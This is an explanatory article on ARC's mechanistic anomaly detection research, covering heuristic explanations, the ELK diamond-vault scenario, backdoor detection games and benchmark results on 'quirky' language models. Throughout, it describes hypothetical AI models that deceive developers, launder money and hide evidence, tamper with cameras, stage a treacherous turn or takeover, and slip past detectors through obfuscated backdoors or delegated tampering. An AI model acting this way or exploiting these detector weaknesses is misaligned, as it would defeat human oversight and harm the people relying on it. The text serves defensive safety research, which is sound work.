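A high estimate means that M did well on x* for some reason that Π leaves out.

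This is an unusual way to use an estimator, because the detector flags an input only when the estimate is wrong. Running the model on x* and scoring the result would give the correct loss, but G must not do this by default. If it did, its estimates would be right for every input and the detector would never flag anything.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* applies the test to a financial assistant that trades stocks and moves money between accounts. A reward program checks that the assistant's actions look legal, then rewards any profit. On the trusted set, the assistant earns its rewards through good trades. In a new situation, it profits by laundering money and hides the evidence, so it again earns a high reward. Neyman argues that studying the assistant's outputs more closely cannot solve the problem in general. A sufficiently advanced reward program would already use everything the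 outputs reveal, so if the deception still succeeds, the remaining evidence is inside the assistant.

### Strange inputs and strange mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that differ from the usual ones. For example, a bank might block a card after a purchase in a new country. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, which may not be the inputs that look unusual.

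Suppose the accounts model receives its first invoice in Icelandic krónur, with the total printed sideways. An ordinary detector would probably flag it, but MAD should let it through if the model reads the total, converts it and matches it with an order as usual. Now suppose a plain invoice from a regular supplier passes every ordinary check, but arrives in a week when the model has inferred that the auditors are away. If the model approves the invoice for a different reason than usual, MAD should flag the approval.

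Language models provide many milder examples of different mechanisms producing the same output. ARC mentions a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may have written the wrong answer because it has not learned the right one, or because it predicts that the character would not know it. A character may also scream because the model treats her as scared or because it treats her as excited. ARC proposed such cases as tests for detectors, since researchers can collect many examples of one mechanism and then check whether a detector flags the other.

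### A circuit with two reasons for the same answer

Neyman's thesis contains an example small enough to follow by hand. A circuit receives three positive whole numbers, a, b and c. It outputs 1 if

$$\max(a, b) = \max(b, c)$$

and 0 otherwise. The usual reason for a 1 is that b is the largest number, because both sides of the equation are then equal to b. If b is not the largest, the circuit can still output 1, but only when a and c happen to be equal.

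If the three numbers are random draws from 1 to 1,000, the chance that b is at least as large as both of the others is about 33.4%. The chance that a and c are equal and larger than b is about 0.05%. This coincidence accounts for about one in 670 of the circuit's 1s.

Suppose an analyst has noticed only the usual reason and gives the estimator one argument: a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever b is at least as large as a and c. Neyman would expect a good estimator to behave as follows.

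| a, b, c | Circuit's output | Estimate from the argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 5 | 1 | 1 | Usual reason |
| 7, 2, 5 | 0 | Close to 0 | No 1 to explain |
| 7, 2, 7 | 1 | Close to 0 | Flag |

The proof does not apply to 7, 2, 7 because b is not the largest number. The estimator must use its default assumption that the two maxima are unrelated and so would rarely be equal. The circuit still outputs 1, and this mismatch exposes the rare reason even though the analyst has never thought of it.

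Leaving out the rare reason lowers simulation accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The omission helps the detector, because the estimator would have predicted a 1 for 7, 2, 7 if the argument had included that reason.

### Why one explanation may not be enough

Suppose a more thorough analyst notices that the circuit also outputs 1 when a equals c, and adds this to the argument. This improves the explanation of the circuit but makes the detector worse, because the estimate for 7, 2, 7 rises to 1 and the detector no longer flags that input.

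The same thing could happen with the vault. Even if no camera in the trusted set was tampered with, the model may assign tampering a small probability, so a complete explanation of its predictions would include how it predicts the view from a tampered camera. That explanation would then also cover a real theft.

ARC's answer is to test a new output against many explanations, each of which leaves out a small part of the whole. Suppose a safe-looking diamond can come about for N separate reasons, and reason k occurs with probability p_k on the trusted distribution. Nobody knows which of the reasons are bad. But if people prepared the trusted set carefully, they may be confident that all the bad reasons together make up no more than a small share ε of the total. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if it covers the rest:

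$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ \ge\ (1 - \varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

For each new output, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. If even that set explains the output, the output passes. Otherwise, the detector treats the output as possibly produced for a bad reason.

In the circuit, the usual reason accounts for 99.85% of the 1s and the coincidence accounts for 0.15%. If ε is 0.2%, the usual reason is plausibly good by itself. It does not explain the output for 7, 2, 7, so the detector flags that output even though the thorough analyst has described the coincidence. The output for 3, 9, 5 passes because every plausibly good set includes the usual reason. The analyst does not have to decide which of the two reasons is suspect.

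If ε were 0.1%, the usual reason would fall just short of the required 99.9%. Every plausibly good set would then have to include the coincidence, and 7, 2, 7 would pass. People therefore have to set ε above the true share of bad cases in the trusted set, which they can only estimate. A higher ε causes more false alarms, because the detector also flags cases that depend on harmless reasons of similar rarity.

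Explanations of real networks do not divide neatly into separate reasons, so ARC extends the rule to sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and leave out others. A new output passes only if every sub-explanation that accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour also accounts for it.

This stronger rule works only with a limit on what counts as a sub-explanation. "The circuit outputs 1 when b is the largest, except on 3, 9, 5" covers practically all the trusted behaviour but fails on 3, 9, 5. A detector that could use exceptions like this could flag any input. ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble dropping terms from a sum, with no freedom to sort individual cases into good and bad. In another version, the detector searches for new arguments after seeing the suspicious input. Neyman similarly warns that this detector may flag everything if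 it searches too hard.

#### Could a theft pass under every explanation?

The stronger rule also depends on the unproven claim that if every small explanation of the trusted behaviour applies to a new input too, then the model's internal computation contains no sign that anything is wrong.

Ramana Kumar doubted this in the discussion below the Alignment Research Center's post, because a model's internal concepts might match human ones only on the trusted set. For example, a group of its neurons might track something that behaves like a stable object in every trusted situation but is not what people mean by one. On a new input, those neurons could work as usual even though the diamond was gone. Christiano asked what would be happening in the vault in such a case, and why the model would predict normal footage. He could not construct an example and tentatively believed that none exists. He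 added that if the model were merely mistaken about the footage, developers could correct it by training on the new data.

Kumar also complained that the approach was unfalsifiable. In a counterexample, the model would have to represent the diamond as unsafe while the usual explanation still applied, and he thought these two conditions directly conflicted. But researchers can test a closely related claim by looking for a computation with two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient program can tell apart.

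Christiano discusses a simple test for prime numbers as a possible case of two mechanisms that no fast method can separate. A number n passes if xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every whole number x, but so do some non-primes, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, and a small change to the test is enough to separate them efficiently. Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that were impossible to separate efficiently, but he had no general argument that such cases cannot exist. The evidence is therefore a few examples, all much simpler than a language model.

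### What happens to the unexplained part

Unlike a proof, a mechanistic anomaly detector does not have to account for the residual until it affects an output. The explanation can omit the rare mechanisms in the residual, as long as it fails noticeably when one of them determines the output.

Suppose an analyst has explained all the parts of the accounts model that affect its answers on the trusted set. Thousands of neurons remain unexplained because they have no effect there, but a group of them detects the ten-letter trigger for a false answer. When a question contains the trigger, these neurons change the answer, and the explanation no longer accounts for it.

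Nobody could realistically find this trigger by guessing, but the detector is given the right string in the input it has to judge. ARC therefore expects recognising an attack when it arrives to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor beforehand. It suggested testing detectors in a game where the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. If defenders won reliably, ARC would take this as meaningful evidence that people can tell a model's mechanisms apart. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a similar setting, in which the defender receives a trained model and a trusted set but knows nothing about the data or the process that produced the weights.

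*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out that language models may also respond to cues their supervisors are unaware of. For instance, a model might learn that flattery earns better ratings from supervisors who do not realise it affects them. A detector could in principle detect that such a cue had begun to influence the model's answers, even if no one had identified the cue. But if the cue already influenced answers throughout the trusted set, the detector would treat it as normal.

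The quality of the explanation still limits what a detector can detect. Suppose the matching process accounts for between 90% and 100% of the variation in approved payments on the trusted set. A hidden mechanism that contributed 5% would stay within the normal range. On the cleaning firm's invoice, where the approved amount was 8,000 euros above average, 5% would be 400 euros. To catch a theft that small, the analyst would need an explanation with a smaller or steadier shortfall on trusted data.

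Another limit is that the trusted set can contain only cases that people can judge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* notes that trusted data may be available only for easy cases. The detector then has to recognise the usual mechanism in harder cases, where that mechanism may look somewhat different even if nothing is wrong.

### Catching a model that stops behaving well

Besides ELK, ARC's main reason for wanting such a detector is deceptive alignment. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu, describes the hope that it could warn of a potential treacherous turn, when a deceptively aligned model stops behaving well.

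In ARC's example, a model that predicts videos secretly aims to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After release, it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, since in both cases the model works out what is true and then decides what to output. A detector that recorded only which parts were active might therefore fail to flag the change.

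ARC hopes to detect the difference by looking at what makes the model's outputs vary. On the trusted set, the model's predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. After the turn, the predictions vary with its strategy.

Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, objected that the deceptive reasoning already happens on the trusted set, so any good explanation of the trusted behaviour would include it. "The model outputs whatever serves its aims" explains the honest predictions and the false ones equally well. Christiano's reply relies on the stronger rule. On the trusted set, the model may consider each time whether to tell the truth, but it always decides to do so. A sub-explanation can replace this reasoning with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the variation in the trusted outputs. When the model decides to lie,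 this sub-explanation no longer accounts for its output, so the detector flags that output.

The reply is convincing if the model's decision is a distinct step that an explanation can isolate. It also assumes that the model was honest on nearly all of the trusted set. If the accounts model had stolen small amounts in more than a fraction ε of the trusted cases, stealing would count as normal behaviour.

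Charlie Steiner, also commenting on the post, worried that if a second AI has to judge whether the first is reasoning normally, a third might have to check the second, and so on. Christiano answered that the detector would instead search for an explanation of the trusted behaviour, and then for a sub-explanation that fails on the new input. Both searches are problems in NP, meaning that a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Developers could then use a powerful but untrusted system to search, and verify what it found. This holds only once somebody has defined explanations precisely enough for a program to check them.

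A checkable explanation may also be impossible to find in practice. ARC wrote in 2022 that its own plan, or any other, had a good chance of failing at this step. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues still listed finding one among the most important and difficult questions for the approach.

#### When the alarm comes too late

Even a perfect detector would not flag a deceptively aligned model until the model acts on its misalignment, because every output before then has its usual explanation. The developers might release the model, let it take over more and more of the company's work, and get their first warning only when it acts against them.

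When the detector flags a case, ARC plans to shut the system down and retrain it on that case. For the accounts model, this could work well if the detector runs before each payment leaves the bank, because the company can hold the payment while somebody investigates. If the company runs the detector overnight to save computing time, it will learn of a theft only after the payment has gone out.

ARC acknowledges that its plan may be inadequate when the stakes are high. A temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, for example if the model were running a power grid that nobody could operate without it. Retraining requires someone to decide what the model should have done in the flagged case, and people may be unable to do that even after the alarm alerts them. In either situation, ARC says, developers would need another mechanism.

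## Which anomalies should raise an alarm

A detector that flags every change of mechanism will also flag harmless changes. The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi gives an example with the diamond. After the AI that guards the vault is released, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place, and the cameras show it there. The AI has done its job, but nobody in the trusted set used nanobots, so its method is new. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of the "usual reason" could include this rescue and exclude tampering with the cameras. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

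The Alignment Research Center had described the same difficulty when it proposed MAD. A diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped a thief, or because somebody tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the defence is as new as the tampering, and the detector may flag both. A commenter on the proposal argued that the most important uses of AI typically have this problem. For a cancer that nobody has cured, there is no usual reason for a cure to work.

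### Too narrow or too broad

False alarms may be manageable as long as new cases come from the same source as the trusted set. Mark Xu argued in his interview with Filan that, after a million clean cases, a detector could flag everything it had not seen before and raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases. At that rate, it would raise about ten false alarms in 10 million answers from the accounts model, and the company could reduce the number by collecting more trusted data.

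The argument works for any single harmless mechanism, because one much more common than one in a million would probably have appeared among a million trusted cases. But a great many rare mechanisms could together still cause frequent false alarms. The 2022 proposal describes a hypothetical case in which a billion equally important kinds of object permanence explain the picture of a stable diamond. If each were equally common, a million trusted cases would contain at most 0.1% of them, and a detector that treated each kind as a separate mechanism would flag nearly every harmless case. The detector therefore has to recognise variants of one mechanism as the same. In Xu's example, a model adds two numbers larger than any it saw in training but uses the same method as before, so the detector should not flag it.

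False alarms become more likely when the world changes. One possible rule is to flag any quantity inside the model that was constant across the trusted data and now has a different value. But if all the trusted data predates 2024, the model's representation of the year may be one of these quantities, and the detector could start flagging every answer on 1 January 2024.

Describing the usual reason more broadly would reduce these alarms, but it could also let harmful behaviour through. For example, "the AI acts so that the cameras show a diamond" covers both the nanobot defence and tampering with the cameras. Filan compared this to a person learning a new board game, whose reasoning is much the same as before if described generally enough. But an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over also reasons as before when it takes that chance, if its reasoning is described that generally.

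Suppose one in 1,000 of the accounts model's answers involves a harmless novelty. Over 10 million answers, a narrow detector that flags all of these, along with all 100 false answers, raises 10,100 alarms, which a company might be willing to investigate. If a new tax law makes one answer in ten a novelty, the detector raises about a million alarms. A broader definition of normal might remove most of them, but it might also let the 100 false answers through.

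Nobody knows how often harmless novelty would set off a real detector. Matolcsi expects an alarm whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill, while others at ARC expected such alarms only in more outlandish situations. He doubts the disagreement means much while nobody has anything close to a working algorithm. One ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among Matolcsi's most serious objections.

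For deceptive alignment, ARC thought it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have a slower, trusted process examine it. A false alarm would then only waste time and effort. But sometimes there is no time for that examination, as in Xu's example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect the meteor, but a misaligned AI might use the same emergency to start a rebellion while people were distracted.

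Retraining on flagged cases risks selecting for models that do not set off the detector. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that a model that learns quickly would need few rounds of retraining before it stopped attempting a takeover. Fewer rounds would reduce this selection but not eliminate it.

### Comparing the model with a slow, trusted one

Safe distillation is a simpler version of the problem that doesn't require defining the usual reason. Suppose developers trust a model T that needs an hour of written reasoning for each answer, and they train a faster and more capable model U to solve the same tasks. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. A new tax law raises no alarm if both models apply it correctly.

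The detector has to work in about the time U takes, since running T on every case would remove the advantage of U. The company could run T on a random 1% of payments, but it would then miss about 99% of the thefts.

According to Matolcsi, ARC thought it would have to solve safe distillation as a step toward MAD. The rough idea was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T, and use them to predict T's answer. He gives a counterexample in which U is a strong chess network and T is the minimax algorithm, which chooses a move by working through the possible continuations of the game and takes exponentially long. The two often choose the same move because both find good moves. But no part of the network has to correspond to any step of the search, so comparing their parts would not reveal when U was deliberately playing badly.

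Matolcsi thinks more realistic pairs are nearly as hopeless to analyze. If U answers immediately while T reasons at length, searches the web and consults people, their agreement depends partly on what the web contains and what those people know, which an analyst could not deduce from either model's weights. He concludes that having T makes the question clearer but no easier to answer.

The chess example is a strong argument against matching parts, but a detector may not need to match them. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using a mechanistic estimator to predict how likely a chess network is to win a particular game. An explanation that captures how the network wins should give a lower estimate in games where it is not playing to win, without any comparison with minimax. This requires an estimator that nobody has yet built for such a network, and a precise definition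 of success, which many tasks other than chess lack.

### Half-finished tampering

Another repair lets the AI protect the diamond in any way and requires only, in Xu's terms, that the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason. Christiano made the same distinction for the cancer cure. The patient may be healthy for a completely new reason, but should look healthy on camera for the normal one.

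ARC uses at least two sensors to make this distinction. Suppose a camera and a scale each register a diamond in the same half of the trusted cases, because a real diamond sets off both. If the sensors were independent, both would register one in only a quarter of the cases. Any explanation of nearly all the trusted behaviour therefore has to include this common cause. It can leave out the possibility that separate faults set off both sensors together, because that almost never happened in the trusted cases.

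On a new input, the detector looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. After the nanobot rescue, each sensor registers a diamond because the diamond is still there. This also accounts for their agreement, so the detector raises no alarm. If the AI has tampered with both sensors, an explanation can include each act of tampering and omit the link between them. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the detector raises an alarm.

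The method needs sensors whose readings are linked only by the diamond. If one computer combines both signals into a report, an AI that altered the report could make the readings agree through a link that was present in every trusted case. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises a related worry about relying on better sensors. If a "sensor reading" is just the value stored in a dataset in some data centre, a successful AI rebellion could change it.

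ARC mostly set the two-sensor method aside in 2022, until it had a clearer account of explanations. Matolcsi describes a later idea that relies on tampering being fragile. The analyst deletes some of the AI's planned actions and predicts what the cameras would then show. An honest defence with half its actions deleted may lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. Half-finished tampering may leave them contradicting each other. The table applies this test to four plans, two of which show where it goes wrong.

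| The AI's plan | Deleted part | Predicted pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and trap the robber | Locking the door | Both cameras show an empty vault | No alarm, correctly |
| Steal the diamond and fake both cameras | Faking camera 2 | Camera 1 shows a diamond, camera 2 an empty vault | Alarm, correctly |
| Steal the diamond and pay a helper to fake both cameras | Paying the helper | Both cameras show an empty vault | No alarm, although the AI arranged the tampering |
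| Guard the diamond and both cameras from a robber who fakes cameras | Guarding the diamond and camera 2 | Camera 1 shows an empty vault, camera 2 a diamond | False alarm |

Checking every possible deletion would take too long, since a plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion subsets. Matolcsi worries less about this than about the other problems, because an efficient search could probably find a revealing subset without trying them all.

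The paid helper is a harder case. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of physical actions, for example the part stating that the helper will fake camera 2. He never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he does not know whether the predicted pictures would still agree if such a fact were deleted. ARC suggests supervising an AI's actions closely for signs that it is delegating the tampering to others. This might catch the payment to the helper, but only if the supervisors can recognise delegation. It also does not help when an honest AI delegates a task to another AI that turns out to be misaligned. A researcher who had returned to ARC agreed in 2026 that its plan offers no guarantee about AI systems built by other AI systems.

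ARC has acknowledged that the false alarm in the last row is a weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. He thinks experiments that delete parts of an AI's input or add noise to its activations are promising. But researchers can run these experiments without heuristic explanations, and he never saw why such explanations would be especially useful for them.

#### Whether a program can tell the mechanisms apart

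All of these repairs assume that some fast program can distinguish tampering from a real diamond by examining the model's computation. Christiano estimated a 20% chance or so that a precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, and his failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it.

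The history of prime numbers also made him cautious. Mathematicians knew the simple primality test that Carmichael numbers pass long before they found, in the 1970s, a fast test that excludes them. Training might similarly produce a model that predicts what the cameras will show when nobody has a way to learn a program that separates real diamonds from fakes. In that case MAD could not work on its own. Other forms of interpretability would fail too, because understanding the model would not provide a fast way to recognise tampering if none existed.

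### When the reason never changes

Matolcsi's objection about deceptive alignment, which resembles Vikrant Varma's, is the hardest to answer. If a model chooses every action because it is the most useful for gaining power in the long term, then betraying its developers has the same "usual reason" as its other actions, and the detector has nothing to flag.

Christiano's reply to Varma also applies here: on the trusted set the outputs vary with the model's beliefs, while its decision to be honest stays constant. In symbols, let b be the answer the model believes to be true and z the answer that best serves its plan. Let s be its decision, with 1 for honesty and 0 for deceit. The model's output is

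$$y = s\,b + (1 - s)\,z$$

An explanation that fixes s at 1 accounts for every trusted answer. When the model deceives and outputs z, this explanation still predicts b, so the detector raises an alarm.

In Xu's example, a model plans to behave well until day 50 and then kill everyone. Training covers only the first 40 days, and the model checks every day whether day 50 has come. An explanation of its good behaviour during training has to include the fact that day 50 has not come. On day 50 this stops being true, and the detector can flag the change even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do.

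Christiano's reply rebuts the claim that nothing changes, at least for a model whose decision is a separate step. But the same equation also describes harmless changes. Let b be the tax due under an old law, z the tax due under a new one, and s a switch that goes from 1 to 0 when the new law takes effect. An explanation that fixes s at 1 fits all the calculations under the old law, so a detector that relies on it will flag correct calculations under the new one. Christiano's narrow definition of the usual reason lets the detector catch the betrayal, but it also brings back the false alarms.

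An accountant can quickly confirm that a tax calculation follows the new law, so a false alarm there does little harm. If the alarm flagged a deceptive answer that no person or trusted model could evaluate, the company would know that something had switched, but not whether the switch was harmful.

The reply also requires s to stay at 1 across nearly all of the trusted set. Matolcsi suspects that no dataset can be both varied enough to be useful and free of small, undetected acts of subversion. Adding more varied cases would reduce false alarms, but each kind of case that people struggle to check gives the model another chance to misbehave unnoticed.

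### MAD's place in ARC's plans in 2026

By 2026, MAD was no longer central to ARC's work. In a personal account of ARC's agenda, Winer lists five ingredients of its plan for aligning a powerful AI and marks only MAD as optional. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. But he writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well in the first place.

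Christiano is more hopeful in the later *Returning to ARC*, but his priorities are the same. He still believes that explanations will help developers train models based on what causes an observation, such as a real diamond, instead of the observation alone. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. In the discussion, he says the main philosophically confusing part of the plan is defining something like "the presence of a diamond" through its effects on observations. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

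ARC might get much of the benefit of anomaly detection without defining the usual reason for a model's behaviour. Christiano proposes using a mechanistic estimator to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects the estimate to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. It should not rise much if nanobots harmlessly defend the diamond, because an investigation would find the diamond safe. However, the estimate could stay low if a takeover left nothing for investigators to find. Christiano therefore suggests estimating what a large investigation would find if people shut down all AI systems at the most incriminating moment. He thinks such estimates would provide most of what people want from the research, though the method would still be "far from bulletproof".

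## Detectors built so far and how they performed

To test a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes reaches its output by an unusual mechanism, and they need to know when it does. Nobody can reliably produce a model that has become deceptive on its own, so researchers plant backdoors. Because they choose the trigger, they can label every test input and count how many triggered inputs the detector flags.

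The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why such tests might be relevant to deception. In the analogy, the backdoored model represents a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger represents a clue that training has ended. The analogy is imperfect because deceptive alignment would come from ordinary training, without an adversary.

### Examining a model and examining an input

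A defender can search a model's weights for a backdoor or check whether a given input triggers one. Searching the weights alone can be futile. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues used a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor in a model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible computation can distinguish this model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

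The same researchers found that a defender who has the input can do better by averaging the model's outputs over many small random changes to that input, which can cancel the backdoor's effect. This works only if the clean model's output changes smoothly with its input.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies detection at the moment of use as a game. The game's functions return only 0 or 1 and belong to a known class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

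1. The defender commits to a detection method, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f.
3. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
4. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
5. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and must decide which pair it is.

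The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. The defender would then have no basis for deciding which had the backdoor.

#### With unlimited computing time

A defender with unlimited time can win with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

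where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and may do no better than guessing if it isn't.

The defender's winning method is to relearn the function from samples. Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and d is 100. The defender runs the function on 20,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspect input. The chance that these samples include any input on which f and f* differ is at most 20%, so the prediction usually matches the original function's output. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output. In this example, the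 defender wins at least about 98% of the time.

For a neural network, d is roughly the number of weights. With a billion weights, the theorem protects the defender only if the two functions differ on far fewer than one input in a billion. The accounts model gives false answers 10,000 times as often as that, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The Alignment Research Center considers this condition reasonable for deceptive alignment, because more frequent misbehaviour would show up in training and be removed. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

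This defence probably wouldn't work against a deceptively aligned model. It relies on random samples missing a randomly chosen trigger, but such a model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. A new model trained by the defender might also become deceptive for the same reasons. The method in the proof also takes exponential time, so the defender would need a faster approximation.

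#### With limited computing time

Christiano and colleagues also prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor that a defender detects barely better than by guessing, even though the defender holds the trigger. The result applies when the functions can be any Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, and the defender's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can scramble a program as thoroughly as most cryptographers believe possible.

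Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this construction. But trained networks are already hard to understand, so a less perfect form of scrambling could cause a similar problem. A defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. Developers who watch a model's training may have a comparable advantage over someone who sees only the finished weights.

#### A defence that uses the mechanism

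There is a much faster defence for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Only about one input in a million reaches a given leaf 20 checks deep.

Suppose trees can have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The defender flags any input that reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep. In the original tree, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach such a leaf. The backdoored tree must differ from the original on the trigger. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both trees, they would also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, which is a larger fraction of inputs than ε allows. The trigger must therefore reach a deep leaf in at least one tree. It rarely does so in the original, so it nearly always does so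 in the backdoored tree.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the tree computed its answer and never runs the tree on other inputs. They think such defences are more likely to carry over to deceptive alignment, but they had few examples.

A logical formula shows why checking each part separately can miss a backdoor. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. The attacker can write this version so that every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. No gate then behaves unusually on the trigger, even though the trigger may be one input among billions. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active.

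### Distance from the usual activations

Most detectors that researchers have tried on language models use simpler statistics. They record the model's activations on the trusted set and measure how far a new input's activations are from the usual ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\text{distance}(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \mu)}$$

Here x is the list of activations on the new input, μ is their average on the trusted set, and Σ contains their variances and covariances. The distance is larger when the activations differ from the average in a direction in which they usually vary little.

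Suppose one neuron of the accounts model tracks the amount on an invoice and another tracks the amount on the matching order. On the trusted set, both neurons' activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

| New input | Invoice neuron | Order neuron | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large invoice, large order | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
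| Large invoice, small order | 1 | −1 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

The second input is closer to the average in ordinary distance, and neither of its activations is unusual alone. But the two neurons' activations nearly always rise and fall together on the trusted set, and on this input they don't. If the activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve and distance is adjusted for this correlation, about 12% of trusted invoices are at least as far from the average as the first input, but only one in 22,000 is at least as far as the second.

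A large distance shows that the activations are unusual, but the cause may be harmless, such as a new type of invoice. An unusual mechanism can also produce a small distance if the activations differ in a way that means and covariances do not capture.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Alex Mallen and colleagues tried this measure on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given "Bob" should label a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, so it should label 34 + 25 = 69 true.

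The detector learned what was usual from Alice's easiest questions alone, and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the right answer was "true", then applied the Mahalanobis distance to the probes' outputs rather than to raw activations. With the best probes, the detector's average AUROC was 0.95.

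That result probably overstated how well such detectors identify a change of mechanism. Every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging examples without that name.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this shortcut harder to use. It introduced 16 names that call for normal answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted set used only four of the normal names, while the test used twelve other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, one of the paper's two models, a detector based on activations did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often did much worse.

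#### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scoring rules on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used activations directly or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Others used estimates of how much altering each attention head's output would change the model's answer. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which is high when a new point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. Another rule counted the active autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted set.

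Among detectors that saw only the trusted set in advance, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. A detector that rephrased the question and measured how much the answer shifted scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test data, the best averages rose to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. This second setup suits a developer who can collect odd cases and improve the detector over time, but it doesn't help catch the first dangerous action.

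The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the average over all detectors and the best result for four datasets.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Is a city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

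Detectors also scored low on Llama for three other datasets, but Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name in those datasets, so there was little to detect. It had learned the difference for populations and reviews, and the detectors still did poorly. The population test was unusually hard because the right answer was always "true" in the easy examples and always "false" in the hard ones, but this can't be the whole explanation, since detectors on Mistral handled the same change.

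Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. The near-perfect scores for arithmetic are therefore little help to a developer with a new task, because the developer cannot tell in advance whether the task resembles addition or sentiment. Choosing the best detector afterwards requires labelled anomalies.

Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features, so these methods mostly succeeded and failed together. Detectors based on attention heads were less correlated with these methods, at 0.60, but a simple combination of the two types did no better than either alone.

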